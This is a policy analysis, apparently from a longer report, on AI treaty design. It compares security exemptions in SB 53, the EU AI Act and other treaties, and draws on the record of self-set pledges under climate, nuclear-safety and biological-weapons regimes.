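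Foreign investment does not always fall when a country is on the Financial Action Task Force's grey list. The United Arab Emirates was on the list from March 2022 to February 2024, and the foreign direct investment it received rose in both 2022 and 2023. Investors may accept extra checks when the opportunities are good enough.

#### Does the pressure reach the leading AI powers?

Neither the United States nor China has been on the grey list. Both are FATF members, and the FATF decides by consensus, so each could resist its own listing. Large states can also rely on other states for protection. The FATF suspended Russia's membership in February 2023, a year after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, but Ukraine's repeated requests to blacklist Russia failed.

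The IMF working paper's estimate is also of little use for predicting what a listing would do to the United States. Most international banks need access to dollars, and investors around the world hold American government debt as a safe asset, so they could not avoid the country as easily as they could a small economy.

The United States has received a poor assessment without suffering much. In 2016 the FATF gave it the lowest possible rating for transparency about who really owns companies. Congress responded at the start of 2021 by passing a law that required most small companies to report their owners to the government. In March 2025 the Treasury exempted all American companies from the requirement, and there was no obvious flight of capital.

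The FATF judges every country against the same standards, so banks can take a listing as a sign that a country's controls are weak. An AI grey list under a hybrid treaty would be harder to interpret, because a state that fell slightly short of an ambitious pledge could be listed while one that kept a very modest pledge was not. Unless the treaty also set a common minimum, investors would learn little from the list about which state was safer. The list would also put the most pressure on smaller states that want foreign money for data centres, and much less on the two countries where most frontier AI development takes place.

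## Security exemptions and state ownership

Governments can lawfully keep much of their work on AI secret, and courts, investors and treaty partners can respond only to what they find out. A security exemption removes defence or national security activity from a duty, or lets a party withhold information about that activity. State ownership raises a separate issue because the government that makes a pledge also controls the developer that has to carry it out.

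Security exemptions and state ownership can exist without each other. When a private company adapts a model for an army under a classified contract, the work may be exempt even though the state owns no part of the company. In September 2025, two public universities in Switzerland and the country's national supercomputing centre released a language model called Apertus. The state funds all three institutions, yet they published the model's weights and documented its training data.

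Treaty drafters can narrow a security exemption or require a state to give notice when it uses one. Neither change addresses the problem with state ownership, which is that a government would have to police itself.

### What SB 53 lets companies leave out

Under SB 53, a developer may redact from its documents what is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. Under the version the California Legislature passed, it must describe and justify each redaction and keep the full text for five years.

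Suppose a framework explains how a company tests whether its model can help design a nerve agent. The company could black out the test questions, say that publishing them would help an attacker, and keep the unredacted version. Readers would know that something was missing and roughly what it was.

If a company blacked out its whole chapter on chemical weapons, the Attorney General could seek a penalty by arguing that the redaction was unnecessary and that the published document therefore did not comply. SB 53 does not give officials automatic access to the full text, so the state would probably have to demand it through an investigation or a lawsuit. The text should still exist, because the company must keep it for five years.

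The public also does not see companies' summaries of the risks from their internal models. These summaries are exempt from the state's public records law, and the Office of Emergency Services must restrict them to staff who need to know. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) point out that SB 53 does not specify what companies must disclose about these models. They recommend a brief public summary and a fuller account sent through secure channels to regulators and trusted outsiders.

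#### Work for the federal government

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk excludes risks from "lawful activity of the federal government". According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), legislators added this exclusion, among others, to address opponents' concerns. A model that the armed forces use is still a frontier model, and its developer still has to manage its other risks. But the developer's framework would not have to cover the risk of the armed forces lawfully using the model to attack an enemy's power grid.

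The exclusion also affects whistleblowers, because SB 53's protection for employees who warn of a catastrophic danger uses the same definition. An employee who thinks a lawful federal programme could kill thousands of people would have to look for protection elsewhere.

Under a clause near the end of SB 53, the law does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a federal body and a frontier developer (AGORA copy). For example, if a contract forbids a company to reveal that a classified model exists, the company cannot also publish the safety report that SB 53 would normally require, so the contract would prevail even though California had no part in writing it. No developer is known to have relied on this clause, but if one did so under a secret contract, the public might never learn of it.

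### The exclusions in European law

The EU AI Act does not apply to AI systems on the market or in use "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". It makes no difference whether a government or a company is responsible for them. The text published by the Council of the European Union explains how this works when a system has more than one use:

- If a company builds a surveillance system for an intelligence service and nobody else, the Act does not apply.
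- If the police later borrow that system for ordinary law enforcement, the Act applies to their use, and they must ensure that the system complies.
- If the company sells the system to both from the start, it must comply with the Act, although the intelligence service's own use remains exempt.

The EU AI Act's security exclusion covers AI systems, whereas its duties for frontier developers concern general-purpose models on the EU market. A developer that sells a model to the public appears to still have those duties even if it also supplies armed forces. However, the Act also excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. A government laboratory that built a model and never supplied it to anyone might therefore have no duties under these rules, even without a security reason.

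The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act in July, but the wording on defence and national security is unchanged in *Article 2 Scope*, a compliance company's copy of the amended text.

The Council of Europe's AI convention has a looser exclusion. Under its official text (Council of Europe, 2024), a party need not apply it to activities "related to the protection of its national security interests". A system that mainly detects tax fraud but also helps the intelligence service might qualify under that wording, although it would not meet the EU's test of exclusive use. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) calls this a blanket exemption and notes that it applies to any type of entity.

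The convention does not cover national defence at all. The European Commission (2025) explains that this follows from the Council of Europe's founding statute, so the drafters had less choice about defence than about national security.

Activities exempt from the convention on security grounds must still respect international law, including human rights, and the country's democratic institutions. During the negotiations, ECNL (2023), a legal organisation that works with civil society groups, argued that human rights treaties contain no blanket exception for national security. The treaties let governments restrict rights on security grounds only if the restriction is provided for by law, necessary and proportionate.

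An AI safety treaty could include the same condition, but it would probably achieve less. Human rights law already limits what an intelligence service may do to people, but no comparable body of law governs how a military laboratory tests a model that might escape its control.

### Who decides whether an exemption applies

Under SB 53, the developer decides what to redact, but a court can overrule it. EU governments face a similar check when they rely on the AI Act's national security exclusion. The legal scholar Plixavra Vogiatzoglou explains in *The AI Act National Security Exception* (Verfassungsblog, 2024) that national authorities and the European Commission oversee the exclusion until a case reaches the EU's Court of Justice.

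The Court of Justice of the European Union has tended to read security exceptions narrowly. In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), it held that governments could not rely on the national security exception when they required private companies to process communications data. The AI Act's exclusion also covers private companies, so it arguably conflicts with that ruling.

The court also distinguishes national security from public security, which EU law does regulate. A threat to national security must be serious and either present or foreseeable, while public security includes general and permanent risks such as serious crime. Vogiatzoglou doubts that a developer could apply this test while building a system, before anyone knows which threats it will face. National authorities may also apply the test differently, and critics fear that some governments will stretch the exclusion to cover border control.

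The convention lets each party decide whether to use the security exemption, and Article 3 does not require a party to tell the others when it does. Members of the Council of Europe still answer to the European Court of Human Rights if an exempt system violates someone's rights. The United States signed the convention in September 2024 but is not subject to that court.

#### The security exception in trade law

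World trade rules let a country take any action "which it considers necessary" for its essential security in circumstances such as war or another international emergency. Russia and the United States have both argued that these words leave the decision entirely to the country concerned.

A WTO panel rejected that reading in 2019, in a case Ukraine brought over Russian restrictions on goods in transit. The panel held that it could check for itself whether an emergency existed. It then found that one did and ruled for Russia.

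The United States lost a similar argument in December 2022, when WTO panels ruled that its steel and aluminium tariffs did not meet the exception's conditions. The American government replied that the WTO had no authority to review its security decisions and kept the tariffs. Even when a treaty provides for outside review of security claims, a powerful state may ignore the result.

### Nuclear material for submarines

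Nuclear inspection agreements contain an exemption for military use, but a state must give notice to use it. The Non-Proliferation Treaty does not forbid nuclear-powered warships, so a state may want to withdraw uranium from inspection to fuel a submarine.

Paragraph 14 of INFCIRC/153, the IAEA's model for these agreements, sets out what the state must do:

1. It tells the agency about the activity and confirms that it will not use the material for nuclear weapons, or break any separate promise to use it only peacefully.
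2. It agrees with the agency on the period or circumstances in which inspections will not apply.
3. It keeps the agency informed of the total quantity and composition of the exempt material.
4. Inspections resume as soon as the material returns to peaceful use.

The agency's agreement covers timing, procedures and reporting. The agency does not approve the military activity or receive classified information about it.

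Nobody knows how well this provision would work. Canada made plans in 1987 to buy nuclear submarines but dropped them two years later. No state had used the provision when Australia announced in 2021 that it would acquire nuclear submarines with American and British help. Australia then began talks with the agency. The reactors will contain weapons-grade uranium, probably enough in each submarine for several bombs. China has objected that the arrangement undermines the treaty. Australia replies that it will receive the reactors as sealed units and will not enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel.

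A similar rule for AI might require a state to announce that it was moving 50,000 advanced chips into a military programme, and to keep reporting the total. Other governments would learn that the programme existed and roughly how large it was, but not what it did.

The rule would have to apply to chips or data centres, because it would not work for models. If a state moves uranium from a power station to a submarine, inspectors notice that it is missing. But a state could copy a model into a military programme and leave the original where inspectors expected to find it.

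Resuming inspections when a military model enters civilian use would also do less good. A model can cause harm before its release, as the Hugging Face attack showed, so inspectors might arrive too late.

The following table compares the main exemptions.

| Exemption | Who decides first | Required notice | Who can review the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 redactions | Developer | Description and justification, as far as possible | California courts |
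| EU AI Act, Article 2(3) | Government or company concerned | None in the article | National authorities, the Commission and courts |
| Council of Europe convention, Article 3(2) | State | None in the article | European Court of Human Rights, for some parties and only on human rights |
| Nuclear safeguards, paragraph 14 | State | Notice to the agency and continued reporting of totals | Agency agrees procedures but not the activity |

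Some security treaties have no general defence exemption. The Chemical Weapons Convention applies to military sites, and Wasil and colleagues note that its inspectors can go to any member state to look for banned chemicals. A member that suspects another of cheating can request a challenge inspection. The inspected state may cover equipment or restrict access to protect unrelated secrets, but it must then make every reasonable effort to show its compliance in another way. No member is known to have requested a challenge inspection, so this approach is also untested in practice.

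### From private companies to government laboratories

Evidence about how developers respond to regulation becomes less useful as part of a treaty the more the state is involved in development.

#### Private developers

The evidence applies most directly to a private company with no government work. As far as is publicly known, one American example is Safe Superintelligence, a start-up that OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024. In China, DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund that still finances it.

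Private ownership does not make a company independent of its government. China's National Intelligence Law requires organisations to assist the state's intelligence work, and American presidents can use the Defense Production Act to direct private industry in some circumstances. But the company remains separate from the government, which can punish it for breaking the rules.

#### Private developers with defence contracts

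Most leading American developers no longer belong in the first group. In mid-2025 the US Defense Department awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2025), a Georgetown University study of thousands of Chinese military AI contract notices, found that private firms with no reported state ownership were winning work alongside traditional state-owned suppliers.

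The evidence from companies still covers the civilian models these developers sell. It is of little use for judging their classified work, where contract terms may override SB 53 and outsiders cannot check whether the developers do what they promised.

The government's interests also change when it becomes a customer. In February 2026 the Defense Department pressed Anthropic to allow every lawful use of its models. Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. The component argument depends on the government pushing developers to keep their own limits, but in this case it pushed a developer to relax them.

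#### State-backed companies

In 2025, Zhipu, one of China's leading AI developers, raised money from funds owned by several Chinese cities. The United States has no well-known equivalent among its leading AI developers, though its government acquired about 10% of the chipmaker Intel that August.

A state can fine a company it partly owns, but the fine matters less. If a government owns 60% of a company and fines it $1 million, the government bears $600,000 of the fine it collects. The company's managers may also expect the government to protect them. A small shareholding can bring influence too. In 2021 a Chinese state entity bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and gained the right to appoint a director.

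Evidence from environmental law suggests that ownership affects compliance. *When Governments Regulate Governments* (2016), by David Konisky and Manuel Teodoro, compared public and private power plants, hospitals and water utilities in the United States and found that the public ones broke clean air and drinking water laws more often and were less likely to be penalised. The public facilities were mostly local bodies with tight budgets, so the difference may not be the same size in AI. But a treaty's drafters would probably be too optimistic if they used private developers' record to predict how state-backed developers would respond to regulation.

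#### Government laboratories

At the extreme, the state develops AI itself. In November 2025 President Trump ordered the Department of Energy, which owns national laboratories such as Los Alamos, to build a computing platform for training scientific AI models. China's counterparts include the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, a state-backed institute that publishes many of its models.

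Evidence about how developers respond to a law with fines cannot predict how a government department will treat its own laboratory, so the only remaining basis for a prediction is the analogy between companies and states.

Self-supervision went badly in the American nuclear weapons industry. The Department of Energy and its predecessors largely supervised their own plants for decades, in secret, and contaminated several sites. But governments are not always united, and in June 1989 federal agents raided the Rocky Flats plant in Colorado, which the company Rockwell ran for the department. Rockwell pleaded guilty to environmental crimes in 1992 and paid $18.5 million.

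Outside regulators had weaker powers at the time. In April 1992 the US Supreme Court ruled that Ohio could not fine the Department of Energy for past pollution at another weapons plant, because Congress had not clearly waived the federal government's immunity. Congress responded that October with a law allowing states to fine federal facilities for breaking hazardous waste rules. A treaty could ask governments to accept similar supervision of their AI laboratories, but the supervisors would need security clearances and enough independence to use their powers.

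State ownership makes a government's pledges more like a company's safety framework in one respect. A government that pledges to test its own models is making promises about its own conduct, as a company does under SB 53, while a government that regulates private developers is making promises about what other people will do. Companies' habit of weakening their own frameworks may therefore be a better guide to governments that build AI than to governments that only regulate it, provided that competition affects companies and AI-building governments in the same way.

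### Would work move into exempt programmes?

One objection is that security exemptions and state ownership matter little today, because private companies do most frontier development. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* found that industry produced nearly 90% of the notable AI models of 2024. Konstantin Pilz and colleagues estimated in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) that companies' share of computing power in the systems they studied rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025.

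Both figures may understate government work, because neither study could count a secret model or an undisclosed data centre. Pilz and colleagues estimated that their data covered only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputing capacity. Even so, a government programme that matched the largest companies would need so much electricity and so many scarce specialists that it would be hard to hide completely.

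The objection is less convincing for exemptions than for ownership. A private company can do security-exempt work on its own premises, so a treaty would not necessarily cover all private AI development.

Today's figures also reflect conditions without a treaty. If a treaty made ordinary development slower or more public, governments would have a new reason to put sensitive work in programmes the treaty did not cover.

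States have responded to other treaties by moving restricted work to where the rules do not apply. The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground, so the United States and the Soviet Union moved their testing underground. More than two-thirds of all nuclear tests took place after the treaty. The move was still worthwhile because it greatly reduced radioactive fallout. Moving AI work into secret programmes might also have a benefit, protecting models from theft, but it would remove them from outside scrutiny.

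Whaling provides a closer parallel, because states granted the exemption to themselves. An international ban on commercial whaling took effect in the mid-1980s, but the whaling convention let each government issue permits to kill whales for scientific research. Japan began a research programme in 1987 and sold the meat. Australia took Japan to the International Court of Justice, which ruled in 2014 that a later version of the programme, which had killed about 3,600 minke whales since 2005, did not qualify for the exemption.

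The court held that a government's own view could not settle whether its permits were for scientific research. Japan stopped that programme, started a new one the following year, and told the court it would no longer accept its jurisdiction over disputes about marine life. Outside review had limited Japan's use of the exemption for a time, but in 2019 Japan left the whaling convention and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters.

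#### What would hold the work back

Vogiatzoglou doubts that many developers will build separate systems to take advantage of the EU AI Act's exclusion for military and national security uses. Security agencies often lack the money and skills to develop AI without industry, and useful systems tend to start as commercial products. A company that sold to both civilian and military customers would have to maintain compliant and non-compliant versions, which might not be profitable.

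This argument is strong for companies that depend on civilian sales but weaker for a government that wants a strategic advantage, because the government can cover the extra cost and does not need to make a profit. The EU's rule that exempt systems must comply before anyone uses them for civilian purposes would also deter a company more than a government that never meant to sell its model.

Moving training runs into an exempt military programme could be hard to see in a state's reports. Suppose a country carries out ten frontier training runs a year, and its pledge covers eight of them because the other two are military. All eight comply, so the government reports full compliance. The next year it moves three more into the military programme. The remaining five comply, so the government can again report full compliance, although its pledge now covers only 50% of training runs, down from 80%.

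A treaty could also require states to report the share of their country's advanced computing power that exempt programmes use. Charnock and colleagues suggest that companies worried about revealing their plans could publish proportions or other high-level figures about their computing power instead of exact amounts. A government could likewise publish this percentage without saying where the machines are or what they do.

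Other states could compare the figure with what they know about chip sales and data centres. Some governments would still refuse to publish it, because even a percentage would show a rival how much effort they put into military AI.

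## What states have done with self-set pledges

States already write their own pledges and reports under other treaties. Their conduct there is the most direct check on whether the findings about companies hold for states. Three treaties have a useful record:

- The Paris Agreement lets each party choose its own climate target.
- The Convention on Nuclear Safety, in force since 1996, commits its parties to broad principles for nuclear power plants. Every three years or so, each party reports what it is doing to follow them, and the others question it.
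- The members of the Biological Weapons Convention agreed in 1986 to exchange yearly declarations, known as confidence-building measures, about matters such as high-security laboratories, disease outbreaks and vaccine plants.

Only the Paris Agreement has self-set pledges in the full sense. The other two treaties are evidence of what happens when governments describe their own conduct.

### Documents appear, but often late

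Parties to the Paris Agreement were supposed to submit targets for 2035 by 10 February 2025. More than 90% of countries missed the deadline, according to National Herald's *UN warns progress too slow to avert worst climate impacts* (2025). IISD's *Ahead of COP 30, UNFCCC Publishes Synthesis of 64 NDCs* (2025) reports that the UN had received 64 new targets by the end of September, covering about 30% of global emissions.

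COP30, that year's UN climate summit, took place in November. The UN's development agency, UNDP, counted submissions from 53 parties that month and 128 by the end of the year. More than 50 others had planned to announce targets at the summit but postponed them to 2026. By 31 August 2026 the total had reached 154, according to Business Standard's *Current climate pledges will cut emissions by just 6% by 2035* (2026).

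Several AI companies behaved similarly when they published safety frameworks in the days before the Paris AI summit. In both cases, an approaching summit, with rivals and journalists watching, seems to have prompted them to publish without any threat of a fine. The summit was much more effective than the official deadline at getting states to submit climate targets.

The other two treaties have no such rush before a summit, but they do have gaps. The nuclear safety figures come from the Convention on Nuclear Safety's *Summary Report* (2026), which covers the April 2026 review meeting. The biological weapons figures come from CBW Events' *Confidence-building and transparency at WG6* (2025) and from a briefing by Daniel Feakes, head of the Biological Weapons Convention's support office, in the United Nations' *The Sixth Session of the Working Group* (2025).

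| | Filed | Filed on time |
|---|---|---|
| Paris targets for 2035 | 154 of 194 parties by August 2026 | Fewer than 10% |
| Nuclear safety reports for the 2026 meeting | 85 of 98 parties | 74 of 98 |
| Biological weapons declarations | 113 of about 188 parties in 2024 | 67 of 189 in 2025 |

The biological weapons declarations have the lowest filing rate, and states disagree about whether they have to file them at all. CBW Events' *Confidence-building and transparency plus taking stock* (2025) reports that some delegations treated the declarations as voluntary and others as a political obligation, while several wanted to make them mandatory. The low rate suggests that a treaty duty to file increases filing, but the three treaties differ in too many other ways to be sure.

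Some governments fail to report because they lack the means. Feakes listed staff shortages, competing priorities and officials' lack of legal power to demand information from other ministries. His office has run 55 training events since 2022, and the number of states that had never filed a declaration fell from 62 in 2020 to 35 in August 2025. The number filing on time rose from 39 to 67 over the same period. The office can't take credit for all of this improvement, but the trend fits Chayes and Chayes's view that governments often need help more than punishment.

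Lack of means does not explain every delay. The European Union and China have plenty of climate experts, but both submitted their 2035 targets in November 2025, nine months late. China was also late with its nuclear safety report.

The harm from missing reports also depends on which states fail to send them. None of the 13 parties that failed to send a nuclear safety report operates a nuclear power plant, so those missing reports probably do little harm. An AI treaty could likewise tolerate missing reports from states without advanced AI developers, but one from the United States or China would leave out much of the world's frontier AI.

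### States choose the level, and the total is low

If countries carry out their current climate targets, global emissions in 2035 will be 6% below their 2019 level, according to The Straits Times' *World’s climate pledges would cut emissions a tenth of what’s needed* (2026). The reduction would be 9% if they also met the targets they made conditional, for example on foreign aid. Scientists estimate that limiting warming to 1.5°C would take a cut of about 60%, and staying below 2°C would take a cut of about 37%.

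In 2025 the UN estimated a 10% cut. The fall to 6% does not show that countries weakened their targets, because the United States has since left the agreement and the earlier estimate included guesses for parties without a 2035 target. UNFCCC's *Message to Parties and Observers* explains that the UN climate secretariat assumed either that these parties' emissions would stay constant or that they would move gradually towards their long-term goals.

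States have been better than AI developers at putting numbers in their pledges. In an earlier round of pledges, 94% of parties set quantified emissions targets, according to PreventionWeb's *Nationally determined contributions under the Paris Agreement*. The share would probably be lower under an AI treaty, because greenhouse gases are easier to measure than the risk of losing control of a model.

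Even a numerical pledge can require very little. Suppose a country emits 100 million tonnes a year and expects to emit 200 million by 2035. If it pledges to stay 30% below that projection, it can emit 140 million tonnes, 40% more than it emits now. Most emerging and developing economies have pledged cuts from a projection of this kind. A state could write an AI pledge the same way, promising fewer incidents than it would otherwise expect.

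Governments have also resisted a common minimum for nuclear safety. Switzerland proposed amending the Convention on Nuclear Safety to require that new plants be designed to prevent long-term contamination beyond the site and that older plants be upgraded towards the same goal. The parties met in February 2015 but could not agree on the amendment. They instead adopted similar principles in the non-binding Vienna Declaration, and acknowledged their commitment to it in April 2026. California's move from the vetoed SB 1047 to SB 53 was similar in that the regulated parties also preferred duties that left them more discretion.

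### Later climate targets have not brought faster cuts

Companies usually loosened their existing commitments when they revised their frameworks. The Paris Agreement requires each state's new target to go further than its last, so states' record is a test of whether a rule against weakening works.

The International Energy Agency (IEA) calculated how much global carbon dioxide emissions from energy would change each year if countries met their targets. The table shows the results from the IEA's *The new round of NDCs does not imply stronger annual emissions reductions* (2026).

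| Round of targets | Implied change per year |
|---|---|
| First 2030 targets, submitted in 2016 | +0.6% |
| Revised 2030 targets, around the 2021 Glasgow summit | About −1% |
| New targets, mostly for 2035 | +0.4% |
| New targets, if countries also meet conditional ones | −0.3% |

The Glasgow round was much more ambitious than the first, but the latest round implies slower progress. The US withdrawal probably explains part of the difference, since the IEA removed US targets from its totals. Advanced economies' new targets imply emissions cuts of 5.5% a year, while developing economies' targets allow emissions to grow by 2.6% a year, slightly less than the 2.7% allowed by their previous targets.

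These totals do not show whether each party followed the rule. A country can also set a lower emissions target while slowing its cuts. If it emitted 100 million tonnes in 2020 and promised to reach 80 million by 2030, it would be cutting 2 million tonnes a year. A new promise of 75 million by 2035 would require cuts of only 1 million tonnes a year after 2030.

Brazil also weakened its target without changing the headline figure. In 2020 it repeated its aim of cutting emissions to 43% below their 2005 level by 2030, but it used a higher estimate of its 2005 emissions. This raised its permitted emissions in 2030 from about 1.2 billion tonnes to about 1.6 billion. Brazil reversed the change in 2023, after wide criticism. Zhu's proposed list of every changed commitment and its direction would have exposed the problem at once, if the list also covered definitions and baselines.

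National courts can also enforce the rule against weaker targets. In 2021, a Mexican court suspended the country's 2020 target after a challenge by Greenpeace, which considered the target weaker than the original.

Zhu's finding that 75% of material changes loosened a commitment has no equivalent for states, because climate totals don't show changes to individual promises. The rule may have discouraged governments from openly announcing weaker targets, but it has not stopped the overall pace from slowing, and it cannot bind a party that leaves the treaty.

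The nuclear convention encourages improvement more modestly. At each meeting, small groups of countries record "challenges" and "suggestions" for each party, which must respond to them in its next report. In April 2026 the groups recorded 164 challenges and 57 suggestions. SB 53 has no comparable list. An AI treaty could adopt one even if states refused to promise that each pledge would be stronger than the last.

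Treaty members can also fail to update a treaty's rules. The declaration forms under the Biological Weapons Convention have changed little since 1991, with only minor edits in 2011. In December 2025, its members could not agree on a programme of work or rules of procedure for their annual meeting, according to the convention's *Draft report of the 2025 Meeting of States Parties* (2025). They made more progress in August 2026, when they settled the text on confidence-building measures in a draft package. But much of the rest of the package still needs consensus, and only five working days of talks remain, in December, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026).

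### Comparing reports with conduct

Climate pledges are the easiest for outsiders to check. Researchers can estimate a country's carbon dioxide emissions from the fuel it burns, even if its government reports late. The IEA added up the new targets and compared them with earlier rounds without needing anyone's permission. Whether countries meet their targets is less clear so far, because most of the first ones run until 2030.

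Nuclear safety depends more on what governments choose to tell one another. Before the 2026 meeting, parties sent each other 5,481 written questions and answered nearly 99% of them. That is a lot of scrutiny for a process with no penalties, and more than companies give one another under SB 53.

The scrutiny is uneven, however. A third of the parties asked no questions, and the groups that reviewed the reports used different methods. Each group had to adopt its conclusions by consensus, which makes it hard to record a criticism that the country under review rejects. Lithuania's nuclear regulator, VATESI, reports in *Lithuania’s success in implementing the provisions of the Convention on Nuclear Safety* that every party at the meeting agreed the country was meeting its obligations.

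The public sees less than other governments do. Only 12 parties had put their reports on the International Atomic Energy Agency's website by the meeting. The agency posts the rest 90 days after the meeting, except those of countries that object.

Peer review also achieves little once a dispute turns military. Russian forces occupy the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant in Ukraine, and the UK government objects in its *UK statement to the 10th Review Meeting* (2026) that the occupation prevents Ukrainian regulators from controlling the plant. One party told the meeting that it could only partly fulfil its obligations because it had lost control of an installation. Other parties disputed the reporting on Zaporizhzhia, and the meeting only recorded their statements.

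Declarations about biological weapons are the weakest of the three for this purpose. Nobody checks them against what happens in the laboratories, and Feakes stressed that their designers never meant them for judging compliance. About 65% of the states that had filed declarations by August 2025 let only other governments read them.

Other governments make little use of that access. At a workshop in 2024, Feakes's office surveyed about 60 of the officials who handle the declarations. It asked how often they looked at other countries':

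- 29% never did;
- 30% hardly ever did;
- 34% sometimes did;
- 7% did so regularly.

The survey sample is small and may not represent all members, but its respondents are the people most likely to read the declarations. Shearer, Potter and colleagues, in *BWC Confidence-Building Measures*, also list the lack of analysis as one of the system's limits, and doubts about whether the declarations are complete and accurate as another. An AI treaty that only collected reports could also leave them unanalysed. In the survey, 77% of respondents saw value in discussing the declarations together, as parties to the nuclear convention already do with their reports.

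The companies' record is better than the states' in one respect, which is that anybody can read the companies' frameworks. This allowed the Midas Project and journalists to challenge OpenAI and xAI. Such critics never see most of the declarations that states make under the Biological Weapons Convention.

### An experiment on pledge and review

None of these records shows how states would have behaved without the treaties. Barrett and Dannenberg (2016) studied that problem in a laboratory in *An Experimental Investigation into ‘Pledge and Review’ in Climate Negotiations*. Under pledge and review, parties choose their own pledges and then comment on one another's.

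The experiment involved 195 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany, in 39 groups of five. Each student received 5 black chips worth €0.10 each, 15 red chips worth €1 each and a separate fund that was usually €19. Students could keep their chips or contribute them to the group. Every contributed chip paid €0.05 to each of the five members.

The group also faced a possible disaster in which every member would lose €20. If `Q` is the number of chips the group contributed, out of 100, the probability of disaster was:

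- 100% if `Q` was 50 or less;
- `(100 − Q) / 50` if `Q` was above 50.

Since the group had only 25 cheap chips, it had to contribute expensive red ones to have any chance of avoiding the loss. Above 50 chips, each further chip cut the probability of the loss by two percentage points, which was worth €0.40 to each member on average. Including the €0.05 payment, a red chip cost its owner €1 and returned €0.45 to the owner and €2.25 to the group as a whole. The students would all do best if everyone contributed everything, but each would earn more by holding back. States face a similar temptation when restraint is burdensome and its benefits are shared.

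The game had four steps:

1. Each student proposed a target for the group, and the median proposal became the target.
2. Each student pledged a number of chips. The pledge was not binding.
3. The students made a first round of contributions, which everyone could see.
4. They made a second round.

One version of the game had no review. In the other three, students graded one another from 1 (very good) to 6 (insufficient), either after the pledges, between the two rounds of contributions, or at the end. The grades did not affect anyone's earnings.

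In every version, the average pledge fell short of the target and the average contribution fell short of the pledge. Students pledged more when they knew there would be a review, although the statistical evidence for this was weak in places. Contributions changed less, and a review before or between them made no statistically significant difference. With a review at the end, contributions were 19% higher, enough to lower the average risk of disaster from 84% to 62%, but a difference that large would arise about 11% of the time even if the review had no effect.

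With only nine or ten groups in each version, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. Barrett and Dannenberg conclude that review may raise contributions slightly and did no harm. They recommend combining review with other measures.

Students who graded one another straight after the pledges rewarded high pledges, because they had no other information, while those who graded at the end rewarded actual contributions and marked down anyone who had pledged more than they gave. Reviewing states' pledges under an AI treaty only when they were new might therefore encourage impressive promises. Reviewing them again after a few years would put more weight on what states had done.

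Free riders also did a lot of damage. Barrett and Dannenberg counted anyone who gave five chips or fewer in the first round as a free rider. The six groups that were certain to suffer the disaster had 1.7 free riders on average, compared with 0.1 in the 11 most successful groups. Other members cut their second contributions when they saw someone holding back. If a leading AI power ignored its pledge, other governments might likewise do less.

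Students playing for a few euros are an imperfect model of governments. They had no voters or journalists to answer to, which may make review look weaker than it would be in practice. Each could also see exactly what the others had contributed, which probably makes review look stronger than it would be, especially for AI.

### Which pledges experts believe

Victor, Lumkowsky and Dannenberg (2022), in *Determining the credibility of commitments in international climate policy*, asked experts to judge how credible countries' climate pledges were. The experts thought countries with bolder pledges were also more likely to keep them, and they rated Europe's pledges as especially credible.

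The quality of a country's political institutions explained more of the variation in the credibility of its pledges than any other factor. Economic factors, such as the cost of cutting emissions, had no statistically significant effect. For an AI treaty, this suggests considering whether a state has capable ministries and stable policies, as well as what it promises.

The ratings are predictions, and the experts were judging their own countries. UC San Diego's *Will Paris Succeed?* reports that North Americans were the most pessimistic. Marcel Lumkowsky said in Inside Climate News' *Is the Paris Agreement Working?* that the poor American rating was partly due to the survey ending in 2020, during President Trump's first term. The United States has since withdrawn from the agreement a second time, which makes the experts' doubts look reasonable.

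Some of the optimism about other countries may depend on climate finance from abroad. The study also linked low income per person to high expected compliance, and Fei Teng suggests in a comment posted by Tsinghua University that experts in poorer countries were expecting this money. Without it, their governments may not be able to keep their pledges. An AI treaty would have the same weakness if poorer states' pledges to test models depended on foreign equipment or training.

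### Would the parties have done it anyway?

Even if every state kept its AI pledge, the states may have promised only what they were going to do anyway, which is the objection Downs, Rocke and Barsoom raised to Chayes and Chayes. The depth of an agreement has to be measured against what each state would have done without it.

Two invented countries show why this matters. All figures are emissions in millions of tonnes.

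| | Without a pledge | Pledged limit | Actual emissions | Kept its pledge? | Reduction achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 90 | 95 | 90 | Yes | 0 |
| Country B | 100 | 70 | 80 | No | 20 |

Counting only kept promises would favor Country A, although Country B did far more for the climate. The first column is the difficult one because nobody can observe it.

#### The objection applied to states

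*Why Pledge-and-Review Doesn't Work*, part of the advocacy text *A Strategy for International Climate Negotiations*, argues that China had almost stopped increasing its coal use by 2014 because of smog, and then wrote that change into its pledge for the Paris summit. China's coal use later rose to new records, so the change was less settled than this argument implies. But the example shows how easily a government can present an existing policy as a concession.

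The same doubt applies to the Convention on Nuclear Safety, because governments have strong reasons of their own to prevent accidents on their territory and might have done much of what they report without it. Declarations under the Biological Weapons Convention mostly list what already exists, so filing one doesn't require laboratories to change what they do.

#### The objection applied to companies

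Companies' frameworks are as open to this problem as states' pledges are. The U.S. state laws that passed were close to existing industry practice, so even if developers keep every promise under SB 53, that alone will not show that the law made anyone safer.

Companies failed to keep some of their more demanding promises, which supports Downs, Rocke and Barsoom's argument. Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, and xAI soon released a model that exceeded the company's own limit on lying. Anthropic did accept an expensive delay to protect a model against theft, but it might have done so without a framework, since it would not want a competitor to steal the model.

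#### Replies

One answer to this objection is that compliance would be high if the promises were shallow, but also if a deep agreement worked well. High compliance is therefore not evidence that an agreement failed.

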